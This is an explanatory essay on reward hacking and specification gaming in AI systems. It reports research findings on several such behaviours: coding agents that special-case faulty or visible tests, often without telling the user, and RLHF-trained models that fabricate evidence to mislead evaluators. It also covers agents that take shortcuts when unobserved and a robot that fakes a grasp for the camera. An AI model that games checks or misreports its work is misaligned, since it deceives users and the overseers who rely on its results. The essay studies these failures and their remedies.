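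Pan and colleagues wrote their nine proxies to study failures, so five failures out of nine isn't an estimate of how often proxies fail in general. Some of the failures are also debatable. In the diabetes task, larger networks reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues counted this as a failure because the true objective was the patient's expected costs. Laidlaw and colleagues later reversed the roles in the same simulator, which seems more natural. Health was their true objective, and their faulty proxy put too much weight on saving money.

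### Tests with language models

Greater capability does not make the true outcome worse in every newer experiment. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, ranging from a program that reads a data format to the core of an operating system. The agents could see tests of individual features while they worked. Hidden tests checked whether the features worked together, as the instructions required. For a database, the visible tests might join tables and group rows separately, while a hidden test did both in one query.

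Nearly all the agents did very well on the visible tests. Stronger models had smaller gaps between their visible and hidden test scores, though no model closed the gap. The gap was larger in big projects. Its upper end grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program size, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation. Letting agents search for longer didn't reliably shrink the gap, and in several settings the gap grew.

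Zhao and colleagues treat the whole gap as reward hacking, which seems too broad. One agent clearly exploited the visible tests by writing a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up their answers. But an agent that genuinely tries to build a database, and gets the parts working separately but not together, also has a gap, and weaker models may simply write more bugs.

The gap can also widen without the true outcome getting worse. If an agent's program goes from passing 80 percent of visible tests and 60 percent of hidden ones to passing 100 and 70 percent, the gap grows from 20 points to 30 even though the program has improved. Pan and colleagues, however, found that the true reward itself fell.

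Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, trained language models on small grid worlds with a visible reward and a hidden score for what the designer wanted. One grid world, Boat Race, is a small game similar to CoastRunners that gives points for crossing arrows in the right direction. Models with 7 and 14 billion parameters learned to step on and off a single arrow. Their visible reward rose to about 22, while the hidden score for going round the track ended near 0.

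A much larger model that hadn't been through this training drove proper laps, scoring 24 on the visible reward and 48 on the hidden score. Stepping back and forth earned no more visible reward than racing, but the difference was small, and the trained model learned whichever it found first. Another task has a short cut that loses points only when a supervisor is present. The hidden score there was about 10 in the better runs with a 7-billion-parameter model and about 25 with a 14-billion-parameter one, and the visible reward was about 15 points higher than the hidden score in both cases. The larger model did better on both measures but still took the short cut.

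Reward hacking can still appear abruptly as models get larger. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) found that in one test environment, models visibly hacked the reward only above a certain size, where they also showed signs of being able to predict what the grader would accept.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) argues that hacking gets worse as models get smarter, because exploiting a flawed score takes less effort than doing the task. This explanation is incomplete, because a smarter model also finds the task easier. In the older experiments, for example, larger Riverraid agents that were rewarded for surviving without shooting flew better and got higher true scores.

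How much a model hacks its reward seems to depend largely on the reward itself. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) varied both the reward and the size of the model, up to 32 billion parameters. A reward based only on outcomes still pointed the wrong way at the largest size. A reward that also took account of the answer improved results on average at every size, and larger models then hacked less. Using a larger model is therefore a poor substitute for fixing the reward, and even the best combination of reward and model size left a hacking rate of 11.9 percent.

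### Staying near a trusted policy

If a proxy is reliable for ordinary behaviour, penalising the system for moving too far from a policy that people already trust can limit the damage. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) treats the reward as a mixture of true quality and a spurious component, and shows that the spurious component can dominate as this penalty weakens.

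Suppose the trusted policy gives a good answer 95 percent of the time and a bad one 5 percent of the time. The good answer has a true quality of 0.8 and the bad one 0.3, but the bad answer is long and impressive, so the proxy gives it 0.65 and the good answer only 0.5. With the usual form of penalty, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(proxy reward/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty, and then rescales. The bad answer's share rises to only 6 percent at λ = 1, but to 51 percent at λ = 0.05 and 99 percent at λ = 0.02. A strong penalty prevents most of the harm here because it prevents training from changing the policy much.

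Laidlaw and colleagues work out how much movement is safe. Measuring both gains in standard deviations under the base policy, they prove that

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × D)]

Here r is the correlation between the proxy and the true reward under the base policy, and D is the chi-squared divergence between the new policy and the base policy. D is 0 if the new policy visits the same states and takes the same actions as the base policy, and grows quickly if it often does things the base policy rarely did. With r = 0.8, D = 1 and a proxy gain of 1, the true gain is at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5. If the same proxy gain requires D = 4, the bound is −0.25, so the true outcome may have got worse.

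D covers the states the policy reaches as well as the actions it chooses, while developers of language models usually limit only the choice of actions. The diabetes simulator shows why the difference matters. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step chooses almost the same actions as the trusted one, but over many steps the patient's blood sugar drifts far outside the healthy range.

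Laidlaw and colleagues compared the two kinds of limit in three of the simulations from Pan and colleagues. The table shows true reward, and numbers closer to zero are better:

| Policy | Traffic (thousands) | COVID | Diabetes (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Trained on the proxy with no limit | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| Limit on action choices | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 |
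| Limit on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

The results are good for traffic and diabetes. In the COVID simulation, the limit avoided disaster but achieved little else, since the best policies are far from the trusted one. The figures also somewhat overstate how well the methods would work in practice, because they come from the best penalty strength for each method. A designer who can't measure the true reward can't choose the strength that way, though the theorem gives some guidance if the correlation is known.

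### Discounting uncertain rewards

Another idea is to trust the reward less where there are signs that it might be wrong. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, has the agent keep several estimates of how good each action is and also collects several people's ratings (simulated ones, in the experiments). The agent then chooses the action with the highest value of

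μ / (1 + λ(ασ_m + βσ_h))

where μ is the average estimate, σ_m is the disagreement among the agent's own estimates, σ_h is the disagreement among the raters, and λ, α and β are weights. If an action has an average of 8 but a weighted disagreement of 1, its score is 4, and a reliable action worth 5 beats it.

Singha tested this on a grid with a goal worth 10 points and traps that gave 4 points but represented unwanted behaviour. Visits to the traps fell by 93.6 percent, from about 4,290 to 274 in the last 100 attempts. The average reward also fell, from 166 to 1.2, which Singha says is intentional because the agent gives up the reward from the traps. But 274 visits at 4 points each would add about 11 points per attempt on their own, so an average of 1.2 suggests that the agent rarely reached the goal either and hadn't solved the designer's problem.

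The method also assumes that where the reward is wrong, estimates of it will measurably disagree. Sometimes they will, for example when an agent reaches a situation that nobody has rated. But the points for hitting targets in CoastRunners were certain, so every estimate would have given circling a high score, and the formula would have left that score unchanged.

### Separate constraints

Designers can also keep the proxy and penalise or forbid particular ways of exploiting it. Osei tried this with the cleaning robot that covered dirt with a rug. The new version receives a penalty of 1 each time it covers a patch of dirt, and another 1 if it is still carrying dirt when time runs out. Training subtracts twice the total penalty from the reward, so covering a patch gains 1 for a square that looks clean but loses 2.

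The robot with the penalty matched the original's proxy score of 23, but it took two of the four patches to the bin and covered none. Osei also shows that in this environment

dirt that disappears from view = dirt taken to the bin + total cost

because each patch that disappears is either covered, delivered or still in the robot's hands. If a program stopped the robot as soon as its cost reached some limit K, then the amount delivered could never be more than K below the amount that had disappeared. This is a real guarantee, although Osei used the penalty and didn't test a hard limit.

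For the second robot, three patches disappeared, two reached the bin and the cost was 1. The robot covered nothing, so it must have been carrying the third patch at the end, although Osei says it no longer abandoned dirt. For the first robot, twenty squares looked clean at the start, so a score of 23 means three patches disappeared, but Osei's accounts include only two.

The second robot's training also differed in ways other than the penalty. Half of each training batch came from demonstrations of cleaning as intended, and the robot trained for 800 attempts instead of 500. In an earlier version, the demonstrations gradually dropped out of the robot's memory, and its behaviour went back towards the original despite the penalty. Delivering dirt takes several steps in the right order, which a robot is unlikely to find by chance. A fair test of the penalty would give both robots the same demonstrations,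 on more than one layout.

The equation holds because Osei knew every way to make dirt disappear without delivering it, and put a cost on each one. Laidlaw and colleagues object that constraints in general just move the difficulty from writing the reward to writing the constraints. They are right about exploits nobody has thought of. If the robot could also push dirt under the fridge, doing so would raise the proxy while the cost stayed at zero, and the guarantee would fail. But a constraint can be easier to write than a complete reward, since a designer who has watched a robot hide dirt under a rug can forbid that without deciding how much a clean floor is worth.

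## Can the reward be inferred from people instead of written by hand?

Most people can tell a good backflip from a bad one, but few could write a formula for the difference. Methods that learn a reward from demonstrations don't help much either, because a backflip is hard to demonstrate to a robot, especially one with a single leg. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, asked people only to say which of two attempts looked better.

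### Choosing between two clips

A person watches two video clips of the agent, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. The person can also call it a tie or say that the clips can't be compared, in which case the pair is dropped. A reward model then learns to predict these choices. It gives a reward to every step, and the chance that people prefer clip A depends on the difference between the clips' totals:

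P(A preferred to B) = e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R(A) − R(B)))

R(A) is the total predicted reward over clip A. If R(A) is 2.5 and R(B) is 1.5, the model predicts that people will choose A 73 percent of the time. Training widens the gap between the two totals a little if someone chooses A, and narrows it by more if they choose B, because the model gave B a lower probability.

People also misclick, so Christiano and colleagues assumed that 10 percent of answers are random. This lowers the 73 percent to 0.9 × 0.73 + 0.05, or about 71 percent. The assumption matters most when one clip is clearly better. If the totals differ by 6, the plain formula gives a 0.2 percent chance that the person picks the worse clip, so a single misclick would change the reward model a lot. Allowing for random answers raises that chance to about 5 percent.

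Adding 1 to the reward for every step doesn't change these predictions, because both clips have the same length. In chess, the same bonus would favour long games. Christiano and colleagues avoided this problem by removing endings that depend on what the agent does, such as stopping when a robot falls over, though they did so mainly because such endings give away information about the task.

The policy trains on the predicted rewards while people keep comparing new clips and the reward model keeps learning from their answers. People saw less than 1 percent of what the agents did. On eight simulated robotics tasks, training with 700 comparisons worked nearly as well as training on the true reward. Results on Atari games were mixed, even with 5,500 comparisons. In Qbert, the agent never got past the first level. In the driving game Enduro, it did better than the same algorithm trained on the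 game's score, because raters shaped the reward, without being asked to, by giving credit for any progress towards overtaking.

Teaching the backflip took about 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time, while the simulated robot practised for about 70 hours. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that the researchers also spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand. Their formula multiplied backward rotation by a factor that included the robot's height. It worked, but they found the resulting backflip much less elegant than the one trained from comparisons. The researchers did the comparing themselves, so this is a demonstration rather than a fair test of the two methods.

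The timing of people's feedback also matters. When all the comparisons came at the start of training, the agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to endless rallies. The reward model had learned only part of the goal from the early clips, and nobody was comparing the later ones.

### The robot hand

OpenAI also describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object. Raters watched it through one camera. The robot learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding it.

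The reward depended on what raters could see in the clips, where a real grasp and a fake one looked alike. Both therefore earned about the same reward, and the fake one was presumably easier to learn. OpenAI fixed this case by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped raters judge depth.

Dharna and colleagues use this case to argue that training can lead a model to "deceptively shape" what a person sees. That wording suggests that the robot represented the rater, but it needn't have. The robot only had to try a hand position that raters liked, and training would then make that position more common.

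Collecting more comparisons would have fixed the Pong agent but not the robot hand. More raters looking through the same camera would have made the same mistake, and the reward model would have predicted their mistake more accurately.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found something similar with text in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) is the usual name for this kind of training. They trained small language models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer and the model's argument for it, or ten minutes to judge a program.

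| Task | Source of the training reward | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' errors before training | Errors after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | General chatbot preferences | 9.4 | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Questions | Judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Programs | Two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3% | 45.7% |

The models' answers barely became more accurate. The trained models made up or cherry-picked evidence for wrong answers and wrote faulty programs that still passed the evaluators' own tests. Each question had only two possible answers, so an error rate of 58.5 percent is worse than the 50 percent expected from random guessing.

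The programming result is a bit less surprising than it looks, because Wen and colleagues trained the model on a known weakness in how people evaluated programs. They had noticed that evaluators mostly relied on two or three simple tests, and chose a reward that imitated this. The weakness is realistic, though, and the rewards for the questions came from ordinary human judgements. Evaluators with more time would probably have caught more of the errors.

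### Using a larger model as the rater

Designers want to know how far a policy can safely be trained on an imperfect reward model. Measuring this takes a huge number of judgements, which are expensive to get from people. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used the judgements of a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. They trained smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's choices. They then optimised language models against the proxies and checked the answers with the gold model.

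The gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept going up. This is called overoptimisation. Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the policy's distance from its starting point, which they based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = average of log(new probability / original probability), over the new policy's answers

d = √KL

For example, if a policy originally gave two answers equally often and now gives one of them 90 percent of the time, KL is 0.9 × log 1.8 + 0.1 × log 0.2 = 0.37, and d is 0.61. (These are natural logarithms.)

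They tried two ways of optimising. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. Measured from the starting policy, the gold scores followed these curves:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β are fitted separately for each method. Roughly, α sets the early gain and β sets how quickly the proxy's errors reduce it. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), and the reinforcement-learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1).

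For best-of-n, KL is log n − (n − 1)/n. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gold score changes like this:

| Answers to choose from | Distance d | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.98 | 0.79 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

The decline is slow because the distance d grows slowly with n. Reinforcement learning can reach much larger distances, since each update starts where the last one ended. It also needs a larger distance to get the same improvement, so equal distances don't mean equal amounts of optimisation.

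Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The reinforcement-learning curve is less convincing near the start, where its slope is infinite.

Larger proxies and more comparisons both gave better gold scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies did little better than guessing. A larger policy gained less from training, and its gold score peaked at almost the same distance from the starting policy as the smaller one's. This differs from the traffic simulations, where larger networks found worse exploits, though Gao and colleagues compared only two policy sizes. Penalising distance from the starting policy worked much like stopping early and didn't give a better gold score at any given distance, although they warn that this may depend on the training settings.

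### Why the score falls

Random errors in the proxy aren't enough to explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score is true quality plus independent noise, and both follow a normal distribution. Then, measuring from the averages,

expected true quality = proxy score × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise))

If true quality has variance 4 and the proxy's error has variance 1, 80 percent of any gain in the proxy is a gain in true quality. True quality rises less than the proxy does, but it never goes down.

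For the true reward to go down, the reward model has to be wrong in a different way about unusual answers. Suppose the reward model is trained on answers that range from a sentence to a page, and the longer ones are usually better. It may learn that longer is better. Training the policy on this reward then pushes it towards ten-page answers, where this is no longer true. Gao and colleagues think that errors of this kind account for most of the fall in true reward.

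Their experiment leaves out the robot-hand problem, as they acknowledge. The gold model defines what counts as good, so it can't be fooled the way a person can. With human raters, training could stop at the top of the curve and the policy could still get part of its score from answers that only look right.

### What has changed since 2022

Researchers have since found the same rise and fall in other kinds of training. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning curve to methods that train a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports the same pattern with rubric rewards. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, the decline can start during the first pass through the training data.

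The fall isn't inevitable, however. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that overrates every answer by the same amount. The proxy still ranks the answers perfectly, so picking the highest-scoring one does no harm.

One remedy is to keep collecting comparisons as the policy changes. Gao and colleagues estimated that splitting training into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, would add βd log k to the gold score. They assumed α and β would stay the same across rounds and that each round would start from the previous round's policy.

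Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tried this for four rounds, using small models and a larger model as the rater. In the first round, the gold score eventually fell below its starting level. Pooling the comparisons from every round and restarting from the original policy each time worked best, though improvement slowed after three rounds and a little overoptimisation remained. Continuing from the previous round's policy, the assumption that made Gao and colleagues' estimate easy to calculate, worked badly because a policy that had overoptimised was hard to repair.

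Pooling also gives the last reward model four times as much data as the first, which could explain some of the improvement. But versions that kept the amount of data fixed also avoided the collapse, so fresh comparisons of the current policy's answers seem to help for reasons other than the added data.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how much any set of comparisons can achieve. In a simplified model where the quality of answers follows a normal distribution, they prove that

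gain in true reward ≤ σ√(2 × min{KL, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the spread in quality, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the fraction of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once KL exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the starting policy can't raise the limit. The logarithm grows so slowly that, with p = 1, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises the limit by only 38 percent.

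They tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The best gold score rose in line with √(log M), as predicted. But log M fitted almost as well for the smallest reward model, so the exact shape is less certain than the slow growth. They picked or reweighted answers from a fixed model instead of training a new policy, and used no human raters.

Their theory explains why gains run out, but not why the gold score falls. Under the theory, the proxy could be ideal, meaning that it gives each answer its expected true reward given the comparisons. A policy's proxy score would then equal its true score on average, so raising one would raise the other. Real reward models fall short of this, especially on answers unlike those they trained on. A limited budget is probably better spent on comparing the current policy's answers than on more comparisons of old ones.

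### Treating a written reward as a clue

A reward function written by hand gives useful information even if it is wrong. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the written reward as evidence about what its designer wanted in the situations they had in mind. Sumers and colleagues' listener used similar reasoning to infer what a speaker valued from a remark about mushrooms.

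The method assumes that designers tend to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in the environment they are thinking about:

P(w̃ | w, M) ∝ exp(β × E[w·φ])

- w̃ is the written reward, as a list of weights on features such as squares of grass.
- w is a possible true reward, in the same form.
- M is the environment the designer had in mind.
- φ counts how much of each feature the robot meets when it follows w̃ in M, so E[w·φ] is the true value of that behaviour.
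- β is how good the designer is at choosing rewards. At β = 0, the written reward tells us nothing. (This isn't the β in the overoptimisation curves.)

Multiplying this likelihood by the prior probability of w, and rescaling, gives the probability that w is what the designer wanted.

Suppose Alice wants a robot to reach a target without trampling the lawn. She pictures a garden with two routes, one across six squares of dirt and a short cut across four squares of grass. She writes a reward of −1 for each square of dirt and −3 for each square of grass, which sends the robot along the dirt. She never thinks about lava, so lava gets 0. To keep the sums short, suppose the only other reward she considered treats grass like dirt, which would send the robot across the lawn. Take β = 1 and four possible true rewards that start out equally likely:

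| Possible true reward (dirt, grass, lava) | Value of dirt route | Value of grass route | Chance Alice writes her reward | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1, −3, 0 | −6 | −12 | 99.8% | 32% |
| −1, −1, 0 | −6 | −4 | 12% | 4% |
| −1, −3, −50 | −6 | −12 | 99.8% | 32% |
| −1, −3, +50 | −6 | −12 | 99.8% | 32% |

Alice's reward is good evidence that she cares about the grass, but it is no evidence about lava. The garden had no lava, so any weight on lava, including the 0 she wrote, would have led to the same behaviour there.

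Suppose the robot now has to choose between a direct route that crosses three squares of dirt and one of lava, and a detour that crosses eight squares of dirt. Under the written reward, the direct route scores −3 and the detour −8, so a robot that takes the reward literally goes through the lava. Averaging over the four possibilities doesn't help, because −50 and +50 cancel and the direct route still scores −3. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot plan for the worst plausible reward. The direct route then scores −53, so the robot takes the detour.

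The same caution would keep the robot away from an unfamiliar pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit this and suggest that the robot could ask the designer about whatever it is unsure of.

In simple grid worlds, the method reliably kept robots out of lava. It also helped when two sensors gave matching readings during design but conflicting ones later, just as scoring points in a boat race can at first go along with winning and later not. The robot went to the target that both sensors detected. The method worked less well when a classifier first had to label each square as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could label lava as a target. The researchers generated or chose the written rewards themselves, so these tests don't show how well the method works with the mistakes real designers make.

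### What the method assumes about the designer

The robot has to know which environment the designer had in mind. If it wrongly believed that Alice had tested her reward near lava, it would treat the 0 as intentional.

The true reward must also be among the possibilities the robot considers. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) makes the same assumption about the designer and also needs a prior, a starting probability for each possible reward. If every reward in the prior gave no penalty for lava, planning for the worst case wouldn't make the robot avoid it.

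Inverse reward design's most doubtful assumption is that designers choose well for the environment they are picturing, apart from random slips. Participant 25 in the hungry-and-thirsty study chose badly, because with food and water far apart, the best policy under that reward was to drink forever. A robot using inverse reward design in that layout would conclude that its designer probably liked endless drinking. The method could help if participant 25 had been picturing food right beside the water, where the reward works, and the robot knew this.

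*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) lets the designer write a separate reward for each environment, then infers one true reward from all of them. The designer doesn't have to find a single formula that works in every environment. But the method assumes that, given the true reward, each written reward is independent of the others. This assumption can fail, because a designer who forgets that rewards add up over time will probably make the same mistake in every environment.

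### What people still have to get right

Each approach moves the difficult part of the job somewhere else:

| Approach | What people provide | What they have to get right |
|---|---|---|
| Written reward | A formula | The total score of every behaviour that training might find |
| Comparisons | Choices between clips or answers | Which result is better, judging by what they can see |
| Inverse reward design | A formula and the setting it was meant for | How the formula makes the system behave in that setting |

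Comparisons would probably have caught participant 25's mistake, since anyone watching the agent stand at the water would have rated it lower. They wouldn't have protected Alice's robot if it never encountered lava in training, because the reward model would still have given lava a number that nobody had checked.

Inverse reward design helps in the lava example but does little in the robot hand example. If a designer's formula rewards what looks like a grasp from one camera, and the robot fakes a grasp in the setting the designer had in mind, the method treats the fake as what the designer wanted. A robot could combine the approaches, for instance by asking people for comparisons wherever the written reward gives no information.

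### Should reward design be its own field?

Steven Byrnes, who studies how brains work in order to make AI safe, argues in *We need a field of Reward Function Design* that researchers neglect the question of what to reward. By his estimate, a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning has a few paragraphs on that question, and the rest is about how to maximise whatever reward the designer picked. He sees the same imbalance in neuroscience, where there is a lot of work on how the brain learns from rewards but very little on the innate drives that supply them.

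His main worry resembles the problem with the robot hand. In practice, a penalty for lying is a penalty for getting caught, because it applies only when something detects the lie. Suppose a lie adds 1 to the reward and getting caught subtracts 10. Lying then raises the expected reward whenever the chance of getting caught is below 10 percent. If graders catch half of all lies about simple facts but only 2 percent of lies about obscure ones, training will favour honesty about the simple facts and lying about the obscure ones.

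In a companion piece, *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes calls a reward "behaviorist" if it depends only on visible actions and the state of the world. He argues that nearly all rewards in use are behaviorist, and that they will eventually produce powerful systems that misbehave when they can get away with it. He points out that people can feel proud or guilty about things nobody else will ever know. He thinks this happens because part of the brain's reward depends on what a person is thinking, and that AI researchers could learn from it.

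The part about detection is right, and Wen and colleagues' evaluators are an example. The proposed remedy is more speculative. A reward that depends on a network's internal activity still needs something to interpret that activity, and training could exploit mistakes in the interpretation just as it exploits a rater's mistakes. Byrnes doesn't claim to have a solution, and says it would also be useful to learn that no suitable reward function exists.

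Commenters on the essay raised other objections. Byrnes had contrasted how easily people learn to drive with the years and billions of dollars spent on self-driving cars. Two readers replied that people already have years of experience of the world when they learn to drive, and that roads and cars were designed around human abilities. The contrast is therefore weak evidence about rewards. Another reader asked why anyone should think the brain runs on reinforcement learning, and Byrnes agreed that the claim is controversial and depends on how broadly one defines the term.

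Byrnes expects the most dangerous systems to be a new kind of reinforcement-learning agent rather than descendants of today's language models. One commenter challenges the proposal's scope, replying that reinforcement learning already plays a large and growing part in training language models, and that nobody has a proper field of reward design for those either. This strengthens the case for such a field, which would be useful even if Byrnes is wrong about which systems come next.

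Some of the field already exists. Researchers have proved theorems about reward shaping, proposed checks for reward functions for driving, and studied how people write reward functions. But most of that work is about how to convey a particular task, such as driving without crashing. There is much less work on Byrnes's question, which is what reward would make a very capable system care about people when nobody is checking.

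## Does a system that understands the instruction still pursue the reward?

The agent that circled the lagoon in CoastRunners did not know what a race was. Language models usually know what people mean, but they often still pursue the score when it favours something other than the intended task. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, describes models that exploited bugs in scoring code instead of solving the problem. When METR asked the models about such strategies, they disavowed them and showed that they knew users wouldn't approve.

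Ozer, Demir and Akbas (2026), in *Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence*, tested this on 44 model versions with 20 small programming tasks. Each task had a written specification and five automatic tests, one of which contradicted the specification. One task asked for a function that recognises palindromes, but the fifth test required it to answer "no" for "A man, a plan, a canal: Panama". An honest model would write a correct function, leave that test failing and tell the user why. In 64 percent of 2,640 attempts, the model made the faulty test pass instead, for instance by adding a special case for that phrase.

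The models understood the task. In 99 percent of the attempts where they cheated, their code also passed the four correct tests, about the same share as when they didn't cheat. Threatening a model with shutdown made little difference to how often it cheated.

"Cheating" is a harsh word for some of these attempts. Under the instructions, the task would be accepted only if all the tests passed, so the model had two demands it couldn't both meet. The instructions also banned changing the test file, which the model did in only 8 of the 1,700 cheating attempts. Ozer and colleagues estimate that the model told the user about the conflict in about half of the cheating attempts. Passing a bad test is a defensible response to contradictory orders if the model says it has done so, but much harder to defend if it stays silent, as it did in roughly the other half.

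### Why knowing the task isn't enough

Suppose a model is trained with GRPO on the palindrome task, with a reward of 1 for passing all five tests and 0 otherwise. Of its eight attempts, six are correct functions that fail the faulty test, and two contain the special case. The two attempts with the special case score above the group's average and the six correct functions score below it, so the update makes the special case more likely.

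This calculation doesn't include what the model knows about the test. If a successful attempt includes the sentence "this test is wrong, but I need it to pass", the update makes that sentence more likely along with the rest of the answer. Understanding the task can even help the model cheat, because a model that sees which test is wrong also knows which input needs the special case.

### Reward as a goal and reward as reinforcement

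Researchers disagree about what a model learns from this kind of training. Some expect training on many tasks to produce systems that aim at reward itself. Each task has its own tricks, but working out what the grader rewards is useful in all of them, so training keeps strengthening it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, calls such a system a reward-seeker and defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

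Alex Turner argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that reward reinforces whatever computations led to it and need not become the system's goal. The policy-gradient update multiplies a change to the parameters by the reward, and the policy may never observe that number. A robot rewarded for collecting cans might therefore become disposed to collect cans without having any concept of reward. Training cannot strengthen thoughts about the reward counter if the robot has never had them.

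The two views predict different behaviour when the grader changes. Suppose training has rewarded a model for passing tests, and the model then learns that the grader will ignore the tests and reward short code. A reward-seeker would start writing short code at once, while a model with a habit of passing tests would keep passing them until more training changed the habit. But either model could add the special case for the palindrome, so a high rate of cheating doesn't show which kind a model is.

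Turner seems right that nothing in the mathematics of reinforcement learning makes reward a system's goal, but that doesn't show that reward never becomes the goal. Language models' training text describes graders and unit tests, so their reasoning during reinforcement learning sometimes refers to them. The updates strengthen that reasoning when it leads to higher scores.

A model could also fall between the two, satisfying its grader as a means to something else, such as avoiding further changes to itself. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several motives close to reward-seeking are at least as plausible, and that they carry different risks.

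### CoinRun and the coin at the end of the level

Even with a correct reward, a system can learn the wrong goal, as the queen-hunting chess program did. The best-known case of this goal misgeneralisation comes from CoinRun, a simple platform game in which the agent gets a reward for reaching a coin. In experiments published in 2022, Langosco and colleagues always put the coin at the right-hand end of the level during training, and the agent learned to run to the right. When they put the coin somewhere else, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level.

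The reward function was fine, since running past the coin earned nothing. But in training, "get the coin" and "run right" led to the same behaviour, so an agent with either goal could collect 1,000 coins over 1,000 levels. If the coin were out of the way in 20 of those levels, an agent that only ran right would collect 980, and the intended goal would earn slightly more reward.

Language models have the same problem, but with more candidate goals. A model trained on programming could learn to do what the user wants, to pass the tests, or to satisfy the grader. When the tests are accurate, all three goals can lead to the same code and the same reward.

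Adding more varied levels can fix the problem in CoinRun, but Højmark and colleagues warn that the equivalent fix may not work on a reward-seeker. If designers add tasks where passing the tests is not the same as helping the user, and grade them correctly, a model that aims only to pass tests will lose reward. A reward-seeker that works out what the new grader rewards will still get full marks, so training will not push it to change.

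### Eight settings for specification gaming

Most early measurements of reward hacking in language models used programming tasks. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, built eight settings, five of them without any programming:

| Setting | What counts as gaming |
|---|---|
| Customer service | Withholding the feedback link more often from angry customers |
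| Data entry | Making up an answer for a task whose file is empty |
| Email assistant | Hiding an email that recommends a rival assistant |
| Sales | Recording an invalid sale to reach a quota |
| Easy programming problems | Passing every test, including an incorrect one |
| Hard programming problems | The same |
| Multiple choice: answers | Picking a wrong answer described as high-scoring |
| Multiple choice: actions | Picking a misaligned action described as high-reward |

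Every model tested from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI gamed most of the settings at least some of the time. xAI's Grok 4 did so most often, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 did so least often. All of these models are now well behind the best available.

In two settings, the rate of gaming is the difference between two other rates. If a model withholds the feedback link from 50 percent of angry customers and 20 percent of friendly ones, its rate of gaming is 30 percent. Negative differences count as zero, so a model that withheld links at random would sometimes get a small positive rate by chance. Small rates in these settings are therefore weak evidence of gaming.

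Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of models. In each pair, developers had made the second model by training the first with reinforcement learning to improve its reasoning. The second model gamed the settings more often in all four pairs, with relative increases of 32 to 170 percent (a rise from 10 to 17 percent is a relative increase of 70 percent). On average, the rate rose by 301 percent in the programming settings and 43 percent in the others, which fits with much of the training having been on maths and programming.

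Some of this increase probably reflects greater ability rather than a stronger tendency to game tasks. The earlier models had trouble making progress in the more complicated settings, such as data entry, and a model that can't use the tools can't game the task. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues can't tell how much of the gaming comes from exploits that earned reward in training and how much comes from the general style of reasoning that training produces.

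All six models tested gamed the settings more often at high reasoning effort than at low effort, although the error bars overlapped for three of them.

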